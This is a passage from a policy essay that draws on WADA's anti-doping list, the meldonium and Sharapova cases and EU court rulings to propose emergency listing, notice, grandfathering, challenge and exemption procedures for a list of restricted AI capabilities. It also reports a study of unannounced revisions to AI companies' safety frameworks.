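If q is 60%, h is 4, c is 2 and E is 6, each month gained is worth 1.6, and the emergency route is worthwhile if it saves more than 3.75 months. Saving four months, as WADA did on xenon, would barely be enough. With an annual list and a 26-week process, listing a new danger can take up to 18 months, and acting at once would then be worth almost 23 after subtracting E.

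When q is below a third in this example, each month of restriction has negative value. Urgency then weakens the case for listing, because a bad restriction does more damage the sooner it starts. The standard of evidence should be lowered only for a reason such as a lighter restriction or a danger that comes mostly in the first weeks, as the earlier rule for listing under uncertainty implies. Officials in a hurry may be tempted to lower it for the sake of speed, as the US drug law does when it drops five of the eight factors.

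Better evidence is often available within days. In the earlier example, one positive test raised q from 20% to 67%. A second positive from an independent team would raise it to 94%, assuming the two teams' errors are unrelated. If both teams use the same flawed tasks, the second result adds very little, so the second team should design its own version of the test.

An emergency request should include either a dangerous result that a second team has reproduced or a documented incident in which the capability caused or nearly caused serious harm. It should also explain why no existing entry or catch-all clause covers the case, and estimate the harm that would occur before the next edition. The issuer shouldn't require both kinds of evidence, because for a capability such as helping someone make a biological weapon, a second team may be able to repeat the test, but a real incident would be a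 disaster.

### A procedure for an AI list

These steps assume the twice-yearly list and the 26-week calendar described earlier. The deadlines are proposals, and no issuer has tested them on AI.

| When | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | An authorised body files a written request with its evidence |
| By day 3 | A second team repeats the main test, and an emergency panel of five decides, with four votes needed to list |
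| Day 3 | The issuer sends the entry directly to every developer it knows of that could be affected; new releases of covered models stop on receipt |
| By day 10 | The issuer publishes the entry and its reasons, without details that would help an attacker |
| Day 14 | Developers must have restricted the ability in covered models that they already offer |
| Day 45 | The panel answers comments and keeps, narrows or withdraws the entry |
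| Next available scheduled edition | The entry becomes permanent through the ordinary procedure, or it lapses |

Anyone should be able to send the issuer evidence, but only a few bodies should be able to force a decision within three days. The most important is the developer, because it usually learns of a dangerous ability first. The issuer's monitoring staff will sometimes notice a jump in ability across several companies that no single company can see. National security and health agencies may have intelligence about attackers. A group of independent scientists, perhaps any three members of a standing panel, could force a decision if the others had reasons to stay quiet.

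The panel should be separate from the people who requested the listing, for the same reason that prosecutors don't decide verdicts. Its members would need to be reachable at any hour and have no interests in AI companies. Requiring four votes out of five makes it unlikely that one member with a grudge or a hidden interest could decide the outcome, though it also lets two cautious members block an entry. If the panel rejects a request, it should have to record its reasons, so that rejections that turn out badly can be studied too.

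Stopping new releases is quicker than restricting existing models because it is easier to reverse. A company that delays a launch for six weeks loses some revenue, whereas one that removes a feature from a working product may break thousands of customers' systems. The procedure is weakest for models that anyone can download. The issuer can stop the developer from distributing more copies and order hosting companies to stop offering the model, but it can't recall the copies people already have. WADA had the same problem with a gas it couldn't test for. A published ban still affects people who want to follow the rules, as Uiba's agency claimed to do, but it doesn't stop anyone else.

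The entry should bind developers on receipt because a developer that knows about an emergency can't fairly claim surprise. Private notice should be brief because a secret restriction can leave other companies unsure whether they are next, as happened with the Nvidia letters. The seven days before publication give the developer time to close an exploitable weakness, and the published version can omit anything that would still help attackers.

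A temporary entry should not expire before the ordinary procedure can replace it. On the twice-yearly list, replacement takes six to twelve months, depending on when the next evidence deadline falls, so a fixed limit of six months would usually leave a gap. Twelve months would always be enough, provided that an entry also lapses earlier if the first edition to consider it leaves it out. On an annual list the limit would have to be 18 months, which is a strong reason to prefer two editions a year.

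The issuer should exempt approved testers and researchers from every temporary entry. Otherwise the entry would stop them from collecting the evidence the issuer needs to decide whether to confirm it.

### Overuse, capture and entries that never lapse

Once an emergency route exists, officials may use it to avoid the ordinary one. It takes days instead of months and draws fewer objections, and officials are rarely blamed for a listing that has no visible benefit. To discourage this, the issuer could publish the share of new entries that started as emergencies. If more than about a quarter did over two years, the ordinary process was probably too slow, and the issuer should shorten its lead time rather than keep declaring emergencies. A strict limit on the number of emergency entries would be a poor remedy, because real emergencies may come in clusters.

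The panel should check the motives behind the remaining requests. A company could report a rival's model just before a launch, even with weak evidence, and benefit from a delay of a few weeks. The panel should require everyone who makes a request to disclose what they would gain from the listing. The entry should name an ability instead of a company, so that it also covers the accuser's own models and makes a false alarm less attractive.

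Restricting only future releases would create a less obvious form of regulatory capture. A company that had already released a model with the dangerous ability would keep its customers while competitors that had not yet released one had to wait, and it might support the listing for that reason. The step on day 14 removes most of that advantage by applying the restriction to models already on the market.

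Pressure can also loosen restrictions. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and the company expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. The reversal may have been right, but restrictions imposed by letter require no published reasons, so it is hard to tell whether new evidence or lobbying led to the change. A panel that withdraws an AI entry early should have to publish what changed, as it does when it adds one.

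Temporary entries also tend to stay in force past their deadlines. In February 2018 the DEA used a temporary order to put a whole class of drugs related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid, in Schedule I. The order was due to expire in February 2020, but Congress extended the restriction repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025. The class included compounds that nobody had studied, and Schedule I makes research slow and expensive, so the repeated extensions delayed finding out which ones were dangerous. Many people still think the policy was right, since fentanyl and related drugs were killing tens of thousands of Americans a year.

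An issuer can make its own extensions hard to obtain, though it can't stop a legislature from extending a deadline. It could allow one extension of up to six months, approved by a vote of a body other than the emergency panel, and only if a named study is under way and will finish in that time. After an entry lapses, the panel should need new evidence to restore it. Otherwise it could keep a temporary entry in force indefinitely by relisting it each time it expired.

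Argon had no confirmation deadline, so each item in a bundled entry has to be confirmed separately. If an emergency entry covers both hacking tools and models that help write phishing messages, evidence about one should not be enough to put the other on the permanent list. The drafting group should also have to confirm the wording, which will often be the worst part of an entry that five people wrote in three days.

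## Publishing changes and giving notice

A scheduled revision gives people time to prepare, but that time helps little if they don't hear about the change or can't tell what they must do by the start date. WADA had both problems in 2016, after giving its usual three months' notice of a ban on the drug meldonium. By mid-April, laboratories had found the drug in 172 samples.

### Three months' notice for meldonium

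Meldonium is a heart drug made mainly in Latvia and sold in eastern European pharmacies as Mildronate. Several authors, including the manufacturer, had claimed that it improved performance. WADA's experts studied it from 2011, and monitoring in 2015 showed that many athletes were taking it. The Executive Committee approved a ban on 16 September 2015, and WADA published it on 29 September. The ban took effect on 1 January 2016 and applied in and out of competition.

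The ban covered any trace of meldonium in a sample, so it could catch athletes who had stopped taking the drug before January, as some said they had. In mid-April WADA's *Notice* (2016) told sports bodies that a drug should have cleared an athlete's system by the day a ban begins. WADA also admitted that it lacked clear data on how long meldonium takes to clear. It does not study this before it lists a drug, "for reasons of efficiency", and relies on figures from the manufacturer. WADA's *Notice* (2016) of 30 June added that it had received none for meldonium.

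Early results from studies WADA commissioned after the ban showed that the drug leaves the body in two phases. Concentrations in urine stay above 10 micrograms per millilitre (µg/mL) for the first three days. The rest leaves much more slowly, with a half-life of more than 100 hours, and traces can remain for months.

Suppose an athlete stopped taking the drug on the day WADA published the ban, and the slow phase of elimination began at 2 µg/mL. The concentration would have to halve about 4.3 times to reach 0.1 µg/mL, roughly the lowest level laboratories could detect. That takes 18 days with a half-life of 100 hours but 90 days with a half-life of 500 hours, which is almost the whole notice period. WADA could not have told this athlete in September whether three months was long enough. The following June, it conceded that some positive tests might come from use before it published the ban.

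The April notice set temporary limits. Sports bodies were to pursue any case above 15 µg/mL, which WADA took as a sign of recent use, and any case above 1 µg/mL if the sample was taken in March or later. They could put many of the remaining cases on hold until more studies were complete. While a case was on hold, they could keep the athlete suspended or let the athlete compete at the risk of losing every result later.

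The June notice replaced those limits with the following ones, in µg/mL:

| Date of sample | Ordinary case | Ordinary case, with WADA's scientific help on request | Panel may find no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 29 February 2016 | Above 15 | 5 to 15 | Below 5 |
| 1 March to 30 September 2016 | Above 5 | 1 to 5 | Below 1 |
| After 30 September 2016 | Any detectable amount | – | – |

An athlete in the last column received no ban unless other evidence showed use in 2016. WADA accepted that the athlete's results could also stand if nothing showed use after 29 September 2015, the date it published the List. An athlete known to have stopped in November 2015 would therefore receive no ban but could lose a medal won in January 2016.

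These limits could not reliably distinguish use before 1 January from use after it. The tennis player Maria Sharapova gave a sample on 2 February 2016 that contained 0.89 µg/mL of meldonium. The tennis authorities accepted that the drug came from tablets she had taken during a tournament in January. If another athlete had given the same sample and denied any use in 2016, a panel could have found no fault. The limits could also be too strict in the first days of January, because a dose on New Year's Eve might still produce a reading above 15 µg/mL a day or two later.

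WADA was probably right to err towards leniency. Letting off some athletes who broke the rule for a few months did less harm than banning people who had stopped in time, and the limits expired on 30 September. But WADA could have worked out the limits before the ban began, so that athletes would have known when to stop.

WADA's president, Craig Reedie, conceded only part of this. He called the situation "unprecedented" but said there was "no doubt" about the drug's status or the principle of strict liability (WADA, 2016). Sharapova's lawyers accused WADA of "troubling and indefensible mistakes" and argued that an agency that knew how many athletes took the drug had a duty to warn them. The International Tennis Federation (ITF) replied that she could have learned of the ban from a website, an email or a telephone hotline. That is a reasonable answer for athletes who didn't know about the ban,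 but not for those who knew and stopped taking the drug, because in October 2015 they couldn't have learned from any hotline how long it would stay in their bodies.

### What the arbitrators said about notice

Sharapova had taken Mildronate since 2006, at first on a doctor's prescription. Her sample from the Australian Open on 26 January 2016 contained 120 µg/mL, eight times the highest limit in WADA's notices. Because she had taken the drug that morning, her appeal depended on how much she was to blame for not knowing about the ban, not on how long the drug stays in the body.

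The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Maria Sharapova v. International Tennis Federation* (2016) describes several points at which Sharapova could have learned of the meldonium ban but didn't. The Prohibited List uses generic names, so it included meldonium but not the brand name Mildronate, which appeared only in WADA's accompanying summary of changes. Her agent, who checked the List for her, thought Mildronate was the name of the ingredient, and he skipped the check at the end of 2015 because of personal problems. On 22 December the ITF emailed his agency about the main changes to its anti-doping programme but did not highlight meldonium. The ITF also relied on the women's tour to hand out a card with the new rules, and nobody checked whether players received it.

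A tribunal banned her for two years in June 2016. On appeal, the arbitrators reduced this to 15 months, finding that she had some justification for seeing little risk, partly because she had used the medicine for ten years without trouble and had started it on medical advice. They also noted that neither WADA nor the tennis bodies had specifically warned about meldonium. Anti-doping organisations, they wrote, should take reasonable steps to tell athletes about significant changes, such as a newly banned substance and its brand names. The ITF had done so for another substance, DMBA. The arbitrators were troubled that the ITF's notices of "Significant Changes" had covered only procedure.

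Weak notice reduced Sharapova's penalty but did not undo the violation. The arbitrators could have cut the ban to 12 months but stopped at 15, because she had never supervised her agent's checks and had not declared the drug on her doping control forms. They did not question the ban on meldonium itself. WADA (2016) said it respected the decision, and the ITF issued a statement answering the criticism that followed (IBTimes UK, *ITF challenge Maria Sharapova criticisms after doping ban reduced to 15 months*, 2016).

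The ITF's witness conceded that the right amount of publicity might depend on how much a federation knew about use of the drug in its sport. The ITF had no such information about meldonium, but WADA knew from its monitoring programme that the drug was common. Monitoring data can show where a warning is most needed, though not which athletes to warn. An issuer that lists a monitored item should send the monitoring results out with the notice, so that the bodies closest to the users know how much effort to put into warning them.

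The confusion over names could also affect an AI list. An entry will describe an ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, but a business that uses AI knows only the name of a product. The issuer should keep a public register of covered models under every name the developer uses for them, including the codes programmers use to call them.

### Clarifications after publication

Athletes can also misunderstand a change they have read. WADA changed its rules on taking blood from athletes in three successive editions of the List. Athletes could donate plasma from January 2024, according to an update to Sport Integrity Australia's *Let's talk about blood* (2021). The 2025 edition permitted donation of blood or any of its components at an accredited centre, according to SwimSwam's *WADA Loosens Restrictions on Blood Donations In 2025 Prohibited Substances Updates*. The 2026 edition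 banned withdrawing blood except for analysis, "including medical tests or Doping Control", or for donation at such a centre.

WADA called the 2026 wording on blood removal a clarification. The Athletics Integrity Unit read it as closing a gap, because the earlier rule had covered putting blood back into the body but not taking it out. The wording was a new restriction for some athletes. Doctors treat haemochromatosis, a disorder in which the body stores too much iron, by regularly removing blood. According to UK Anti-Doping, athletes with this condition need a medical exemption for the treatment from January 2026.

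The wording also left researchers unsure whether they could still draw athletes' blood for a study. On 12 December 2025, UK Anti-Doping updated its summary to report WADA's answer that they could if the study had ethical approval. This was 79 days after WADA published the List and 20 days before it took effect. The update also pointed athletes to new guidance on how often they could inhale carbon monoxide for a test and who could supervise it. UK Anti-Doping had added the blood rule to its summary only on 31 October, so athletes who relied on the earlier version had not been told of that change. New Zealand's Sport Integrity Commission mentions no change to the blood rules in its summary of the 2027 edition, so the research exception may still depend on guidance outside the List.

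Some questions will always come up after publication, because thousands of people read the text with their own circumstances in mind. An issuer can collect these questions during the first four weeks of a 12-week notice period and answer them all by the end of the sixth week, which leaves everyone at least six weeks to act on the answers. An answer that relaxes an entry, as the research exception did, can apply at once, but one that extends an entry should wait for the next edition, even if the issuer considers it a clarification. The people it affects have had no notice.

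### Separating conduct before the date from conduct after it

WADA now gives athletes some of the washout guidance that it did not give for meldonium. When it published the ban on tramadol, it promised to recommend a washout period (the time an athlete should leave between the last dose and competition) before the ban took effect, according to Sport Ireland's *Prohibited List 2024* (2023). The period is 24 hours, according to athlete guidance on the website of the German handball federation, DHB (2025). WADA also publishes a table of washout periods for glucocorticoids, which it bans only in competition. It recommends three days for most of these drugs in tablet form, but 60 days for triamcinolone acetonide injected into a muscle. The 2026 edition added a warning that slow-release versions can stay detectable for longer.

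Every change to a restricted list needs a test that separates what people did before the start date from what they did after it. The issuer should have the test ready when it publishes the change. If it has no test, it can set two dates, one when the conduct becomes a violation and a later one when evidence of the conduct is enough by itself to prove a violation. WADA in effect did this for meldonium by waiting nine months before it treated any detectable amount as an ordinary case, but it did so after athletes had lost results and possibly sponsors.

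An AI developer can prove what existed on a given date much more easily than an athlete can. It can compute a hash of the model, a short code that changes if even one number in the file is altered, and send the code to the issuer. The issuer can later check that the model in use is the registered one without holding a copy.

But a matching hash does not prove that the product has stayed the same, because the developer could connect an unchanged model to better tools. The registration should therefore include a description of the tools and the product's score on the test that the entry uses. Even a small repair changes the hash, so developers would need a way to update a registered model without losing its status, as long as its score doesn't rise by more than the test's normal variation.

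### Models that existed before the listing

Developers may already have trained or released models with an ability that the issuer later lists. The issuer could exempt these models, but a dangerous one would then stay available for as long as its developer chose to offer it. Developers would also have a reason to release models early. If a listing took effect 12 weeks after publication, a developer that had planned a release in the fourth month could bring it forward and keep the exemption permanently. The issuer could instead penalise developers for earlier releases, but that would punish them for breaking a rule that did not yet exist.

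A better approach is to impose no penalty for the earlier release but require the developer to restrict the ability from a set date. WADA's June notice on meldonium suggests how to choose that date. In it, WADA was more lenient with people who had stopped taking the drug before publication than with people who continued after it. For an AI list, the dividing line should be the day the issuer publishes the draft. A developer that releases a model after that day knows that a restriction is likely, so it should get less extra time to comply than a developer that had no warning.

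| Status of the model | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Available through the developer's own service before the draft appeared | Restrict the ability within 12 weeks after the start date |
| Released through that service between the draft and the start date | Restrict the ability by the start date |
| Trained but not yet released on the start date | Meet the entry's conditions before release |
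| Published for anyone to download before the start date | Stop distributing it by the start date and ask hosting sites to remove it |
| Trained further after the start date, so that its score rises | Treat it as a new model |

The extra 12 weeks are mainly for customers. A hospital or bank that has built a product on a model may need to replace it if the developer removes an ability, and these customers usually won't read the issuer's announcements. Developers should have to tell affected customers within a week of publication. If the danger is too great to allow the extra time, the issuer should use the emergency route.

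A training run under way on the start date is harder to deal with, because the developer may not yet know whether the model will have the listed ability. If the entry restricts only release, the developer can finish training before testing the model. If it also restricts development, the developer should test the unfinished model on the start date and regularly after that.

Notice given after a model's release has little effect on copies people have already downloaded, so the issuer should monitor downloadable models closely before release. It can still act against companies that offer them as a service.

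California law offers a partial precedent. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, places duties on developers when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. According to the National Law Review, they must publish a report on the model by the time they release it. A developer can therefore keep offering an unchanged model without a new report. That is sensible for a duty to publish information, but a list that treated dangerous abilities the same way would not cover the most widely used models. The word "substantially" also leaves a lot to judgement, so the table uses a test score instead.

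### Changes that the publisher does not announce

AI companies often don't tell people what they have changed when they revise their own safety frameworks, though the discussion so far has assumed that issuers do. Zhu calls this silent revision, and found that companies' own accounts omitted or only partly identified 64% of the material changes to their commitments.

Zhu collected 43 versions of frameworks from 12 developers, and any explanations the companies had published for their changes. Seven of the companies had published more than one numbered or dated version. He traced 710 commitments, including promises to run a test or to pause training, through 12 revisions. He counted a change as material if it affected a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequences. For each material change, he checked whether someone who read only the company's explanation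 would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

Eight of the 12 revisions came with an explanation, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The companies didn't mention 30% of these changes at all. The figure rises to 64% if it includes changes that a company mentioned only in general terms, such as by writing that it had adjusted procedures without giving the direction. xAI published the other four revisions without any explanation.

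Zhu found that 75% of the material changes weakened or removed a commitment, but that figure covers only commitments he could trace from one version of a framework to the next. It counts commitments that were moved to another document and leaves out 173 new ones. If the new ones are included, the share falls to 48%. Neither percentage measures whether the new commitments matter more or less than the ones that companies weakened.

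Some individual cases are clearer than the totals:

- In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, without mentioning this in its explanation.
- Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by AI progress at about twice the rate of 2020–2024. It replaced this with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and described its definitions as "sharpened".
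- OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling external research and government access, and none of the 12 items in its list of changes mentioned it.
- Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from not releasing it to deploying it with safeguards. Its list of changes announced this plainly.

The list Anthropic deleted was the closest thing in its framework to a monitoring programme. The deletion may have been justified, but a reader would not have learned of it from the company's explanation, which runs to about 14,000 words.

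### How far to trust the percentages

The percentages depend on many close judgements. A version of Anthropic's Claude coded the commitments first, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 individually. He then had the same model repeat the coding three times and re-examined 249 commitments on which any of the runs disagreed with him. This second review lowered the strict figure only from 67% to 64%, but it lowered the lenient figure from 53% to 30%. The lenient figure therefore deserves much less confidence.

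Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed well with Zhu on whether a change was material, but less well on whether the company had announced it. Agreement on the second question was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Researchers conventionally require at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. No person other than Zhu checked the coding.

Anthropic's model also graded Anthropic's own revisions, which is awkward. But in the final coding, 88% of Anthropic's traced changes count as weakened, removed or moved, compared with 67% for the other companies, so there is no sign of favouritism. The general finding seems reliable, because it holds under both readings and the published data include the exact wording of each change. A regulator should not base a penalty on the difference between, say, 57% for OpenAI and 67% for Meta.

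### What California's thirty days leave out

California requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If they materially modify a framework, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The EU's Code of Practice asks for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and companies must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, according to Zhu.

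These duties help because a developer can no longer change its framework and keep the new version private. But a company can write a convincing justification for a revision without listing everything it changed. Zhu points out that California's law doesn't define a material modification. He did not find that silent changes became less common after the law took effect in January 2026. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it, though eight revisions are too few to show a trend.

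A changelog can leave out the substance of a change. In its February 2026 revision, Microsoft changed its commitment to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve. The changelog described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" and omitted that the reviews had become half as frequent.

California's 30-day period also starts after a change is made, whereas WADA gives three months' notice before a change takes effect. A company doesn't need notice of its own decision, but the public has an interest in knowing about a weaker commitment before it takes effect. Regulators could ask developers to announce any weakening of a commitment 30 days in advance and let them strengthen one immediately.

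Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Across eight revisions, companies that published more separate items in their explanations tended to leave fewer changes unmentioned, while the length of the explanation made less difference. The sample is too small for either pattern to be firm. One small Anthropic revision gave a better test, because the company had published the full text with every edit marked. The marked text showed all five material changes, while the two summaries published with it left two of the five unclear or unmentioned.

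Marked text, however, shows every edit in the same way. Anthropic's small revision had 15 blocks of edits, six of them editorial, and the document did not indicate whether two of the five material changes made the rule stricter or looser. Readers therefore need both the marked text, which shows every edit, and a list of changes that identifies the important ones.

### What each revision should publish

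WADA already provides an itemised summary with each List, and gives brief reasons for some items. For example, it changed the dosing intervals for salmeterol to prevent a possible effect on performance. But its title promises only the "major" modifications, and it described the ban on blood withdrawal as a clarification. The issuer of an AI list should publish more:

| Item | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The full text with every edit marked | Lets anybody confirm that the list of changes is complete |
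| An itemised list of changes, each marked as stricter, looser or unchanged in effect | Shows which edits matter |
| The reason for each change and the evidence behind it | Lets developers prepare a challenge, and tells later drafters what to recheck |
| The start date, with any later date on which a test result alone becomes proof | Tells developers when they must comply |
| Rules for existing systems | Prevents disputes like those over meldonium |
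| The test, or a way for developers to have the issuer run it | Lets developers find out whether an entry covers their model |

Here is how one item might look, using the earlier example of an entry on breaking into computers. The numbers and dates are invented.

> Change 4 makes the limit stricter, lowering it from 10 to 8 of the 50 programs in the test set, because two models that scored 8 and 9 broke into a realistic company network during monitoring. The change takes effect on 24 June. Developers that offered a covered model before the draft appeared on 14 January have until 16 September to restrict it. The issuer will test any model free of charge if the developer applies by 1 May.

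Because the issuer has to keep the test set secret, a developer that isn't offered testing could know the limit but not whether its model exceeds it. Similarly, athletes in 2015 knew the date of the ban but not when to stop taking the drug.

The issuer should also keep every edition online under its own version number and never replace a file without changing the number. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced under the same label. Most of the differences were trivial, but Meta's replacement narrowed the scope of its whole framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a detailed changelog for four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

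Publishing changes doesn't ensure that anybody reads them. Each large developer should name a person to receive notices and confirm receipt within a week. A requirement like this would have exposed the gaps in communication in Sharapova's case. About four weeks into the notice period, the issuer could telephone a sample of smaller developers and ask which changes affect them. If many don't know, the issuer still has eight weeks to send specific warnings.

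## Hearing challenges and granting exemptions

Even with clear notice, some people will think an entry is wrong or shouldn't apply to them. WADA lets athletes challenge almost everything in a doping case except the contents of the List. Athletes who need a banned drug as medicine can apply for an exemption.

### What an athlete can contest

Under Article 4.3.3 of the 2027 Code, WADA's decisions are final on whether an item is on the List, which category it belongs to, whether it is banned at all times or only in competition, and whether it is a Specified Substance. Athletes can't challenge these decisions, even by arguing that a drug neither improves performance nor harms health. They can still contest the rest of the case, although the Code makes some arguments harder than others.

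| Question | Open to challenge? | How the challenge works |
|---|---|---|
| Does the substance belong on the List? | No | – |
| Does an unnamed drug fall under the similarity clause? | Yes | The anti-doping organisation must prove the resemblance, as in the Calle Williams case |
| Is the laboratory's method scientifically valid? | Yes | The athlete must notify WADA, then overcome a presumption that an approved or peer-reviewed method is valid |
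| Did the laboratory follow its procedures? | Yes | The athlete must show a lapse that could reasonably have caused the result, and the organisation must then prove that it didn't |
| How much was the athlete to blame? | Yes | The answer affects the length of the ban, not the violation |
| Was the refusal of a medical exemption wrong? | Yes | The athlete appeals to a national body, WADA or CAS |

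When an athlete disputes a laboratory method, WADA has ten days from receiving the case file to join the case. If the case is before CAS and WADA asks for a scientific expert, the panel must appoint one. A sports body's failure to educate its athletes is no defence to a violation, though poor notice can shorten a ban, as it did for Maria Sharapova.

An athlete therefore can't argue that sport should permit nandrolone, an anabolic steroid, but can argue that the limit used to tell natural nandrolone from doping has no scientific basis. Under an AI list with the same rule, a developer accused of releasing a model above a limit could not argue that breaking into computers is harmless, but could argue that the testers had set up the test wrongly, or that the secret test programs had leaked and the model had memorised the answers.

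### Why WADA allows no challenge to the List

If athletes could dispute the List, every case could reopen the science, and panels would reach different answers. Suppose the athletes behind all 172 early meldonium findings had argued that the drug didn't belong on the List, and each panel had a 1% chance of agreeing. If the panels decided independently, the chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.99¹⁷², or about 82%. Real panels read each other's decisions, so they wouldn't be fully independent. But CAS panels don't have to follow earlier awards, so a drug could still end up allowed for one athlete and banned for the rest.

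The rule also protects athletes who obeyed the ban. An athlete who successfully challenged the ban would keep a medal won with a drug that rivals had given up. Similar unfairness could arise in AI if one company withheld a model because of an entry on the list, while a competitor released a similar model and successfully challenged the entry in court.

The argument against the rule is that WADA writes each entry and judges the evidence for it, and no tribunal can review the merits. The new criteria, which apply from January 2027, make this worse because they rest on WADA's own determination. An athlete charged over argon in 2018, for example, could not have argued that the gas failed the criteria, although WADA itself decided that it did when it drew up the 2020 List. Under the Code in force until the end of 2026, athletes still serving a ban can ask for a shorter one, but only after WADA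 removes the substance from the List.

The sports bodies and governments that fund WADA have some control over it through their representatives on its Executive Committee. The Code bars arguments about what belongs on the List from individual cases, which seems right provided that people can make them elsewhere and expect an answer. It invites any interested person to comment on the List each year, but it doesn't require WADA to reply.

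### How courts have reviewed anti-doping rules from outside

Athletes can also go to ordinary courts, which don't take their powers from the Code. David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen, two long-distance swimmers, finished first and second in a World Cup race in Brazil in January 1999 and tested positive for nandrolone. The limit was 2 nanograms per millilitre of urine, and their samples contained 9.7 and 3.9. The swimming federation banned them for four years, and CAS confirmed the bans. After experiments showed that eating boar meat, among other foods, could push a person above the limit, CAS reheard the case and halved the bans.

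The swimmers then complained to the European Commission that the limit was unscientific and broke competition law. The Commission rejected the complaint, and a lower EU court agreed, holding that anti-doping rules were purely sporting and therefore outside competition law. The European Court of Justice overturned that reasoning in *Meca-Medina and Majcen v Commission* (2006). It held that the rules must go no further than necessary for the proper conduct of sport, because a wrongful ban could unfairly exclude an athlete from events, and that either the limit or the penalties could be excessive.

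The swimmers still lost, because the court judged the limit by what scientists knew when the sports bodies adopted and applied it. In the studies published by then, the average natural level was a twentieth of the limit, and the highest was nearly a third below the limit. An expert had warned about boar meat in 1993, but the swimmers hadn't shown that most scientists accepted the risk. They also hadn't proposed a better limit or argued that the penalties were too severe. The judgment came more than seven years after the race.

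A careful issuer can meet this standard by showing that the entry had a legitimate aim and fitted the evidence available at the time, which is easy if it published its reasons. The court applied competition law, which a private rule like Article 4.3.3 can't override, so an athlete could presumably bring a similar complaint against a listing today. WADA might then find the listing harder to defend because its new criteria don't mention evidence.

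A later ruling in a football case may make it easier for athletes to reach national courts. A Belgian club, RFC Seraing, had broken FIFA's ban on third-party ownership, which stops outside investors from buying a share in players' future transfer fees. According to ARIA's *Once Upon a Time in RFC Seraing*, CAS upheld FIFA's penalties and Switzerland's highest court refused to set the award aside. The club also sued in Belgium, whose supreme court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the CAS award was binding there.

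The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 1 August 2025 that a sports arbitration award could not be final unless a court in a member state had been able to check it against EU public policy, which includes competition law. Agence Europe's *National courts have power to review decisions of arbitral tribunals* reports the judges' reasoning that international associations generally impose arbitration on athletes and clubs. The ruling covers disputes about sport as an economic activity in the EU, so it should also apply to professional athletes in doping cases.

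Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and "Effective Judicial Review" in (Sports) Arbitration* warns that the ruling could disrupt the system for reviewing arbitration. For the List, the danger would be courts in two countries ruling differently on the same drug, which WADA's rule exists to prevent. If several governments shared an AI list, they should agree in advance on one court to hear disputes about whether an entry is valid.

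### Medical exemptions

An athlete who needs a banned drug for treatment can apply for a therapeutic use exemption. Athletes below international level apply to their national anti-doping organisation, and international athletes apply to their federation. Use that stays within the exemption is not a violation.

If an international athlete already has a national exemption that meets WADA's standard, the federation must accept it. A federation that refuses must give its reasons, and the athlete or the national organisation then has 21 days to ask WADA to review the refusal. While WADA decides, the exemption stays valid in national competitions but not in international ones. Decisions that WADA doesn't overturn can be appealed to CAS, as can WADA's reversals. If an organisation doesn't decide on a proper application within a reasonable time, that counts as a refusal the athlete can appeal, so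 the organisation can't block an appeal by never deciding.

An AI list needs exemptions for similar reasons. A company that defends hospital networks may need a model that can break into them, and a safety researcher may need to study a listed ability to find out how to control it. WADA's conditions for a medical exemption, which are in a separate International Standard, carry over fairly well:

| Condition for an athlete | Possible condition for an AI user |
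|---|---|
| A diagnosed medical condition requires the drug | A documented task requires the ability, such as testing a network that the user owns or has a contract to test |
| The drug will not improve performance beyond normal health | The user gets access only to what the task needs |
| No permitted treatment is a reasonable alternative | A model without the listed ability can't do the job well enough |
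| The need does not result from earlier unauthorised use of a banned drug | The user has not broken the terms of an earlier exemption |

Unlike an athlete's medicine, which stays in the athlete's body, a working attack on a hospital's software can be copied and used to hurt people elsewhere. An AI exemption should therefore also require the user to keep records, store results securely and report leaks.

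The right number of exemptions depends on how much damage one dishonest user could do. Suppose 10,000 people apply and ten of them plan an attack. If vetting catches nine of the ten and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest applicants, it lets in about 9,490 honest users and one attacker. Granting these exemptions does more good than harm if the attacker would do less damage than the total benefit to the honest users. A tool for finding software flaws could plausibly pass this test. A model that helps people build biological weapons would almost certainly fail it, so exemptions for that entry might go only to a few laboratories that use the model under supervision.

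Developers will probably do much of the vetting, because they control access to their models, but refused applicants should be able to appeal to the issuer. A developer might refuse a competitor's security team, or a researcher who has published embarrassing results about its models. If a developer misses the deadline for a decision, that should count as a refusal, as it does in sport. The issuer could also set a common standard so that a defender approved by one developer wouldn't have to start again with the next.

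WADA's 21-day period would be far too slow for a hospital under attack. The Code allows retroactive exemptions in some circumstances, and an AI issuer could do the same for organisations whose identity it had already checked. Those organisations could use the restricted capability at once and justify the use within, say, three days.

### Contesting an EU classification

Unlike athletes, AI developers in the EU already have a formal way to argue that their own case doesn't deserve its classification. The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status that depends mainly on how capable the model is. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the capability condition, or after they learn that it will. With the notification, they can argue that, exceptionally, the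 model poses no such risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission is not persuaded, the classification stands.

The Commission can also designate a model itself, including after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and another six months after each refusal. Its request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account, but the Article doesn't oblige it to reassess the model and sets no deadline for its answer.

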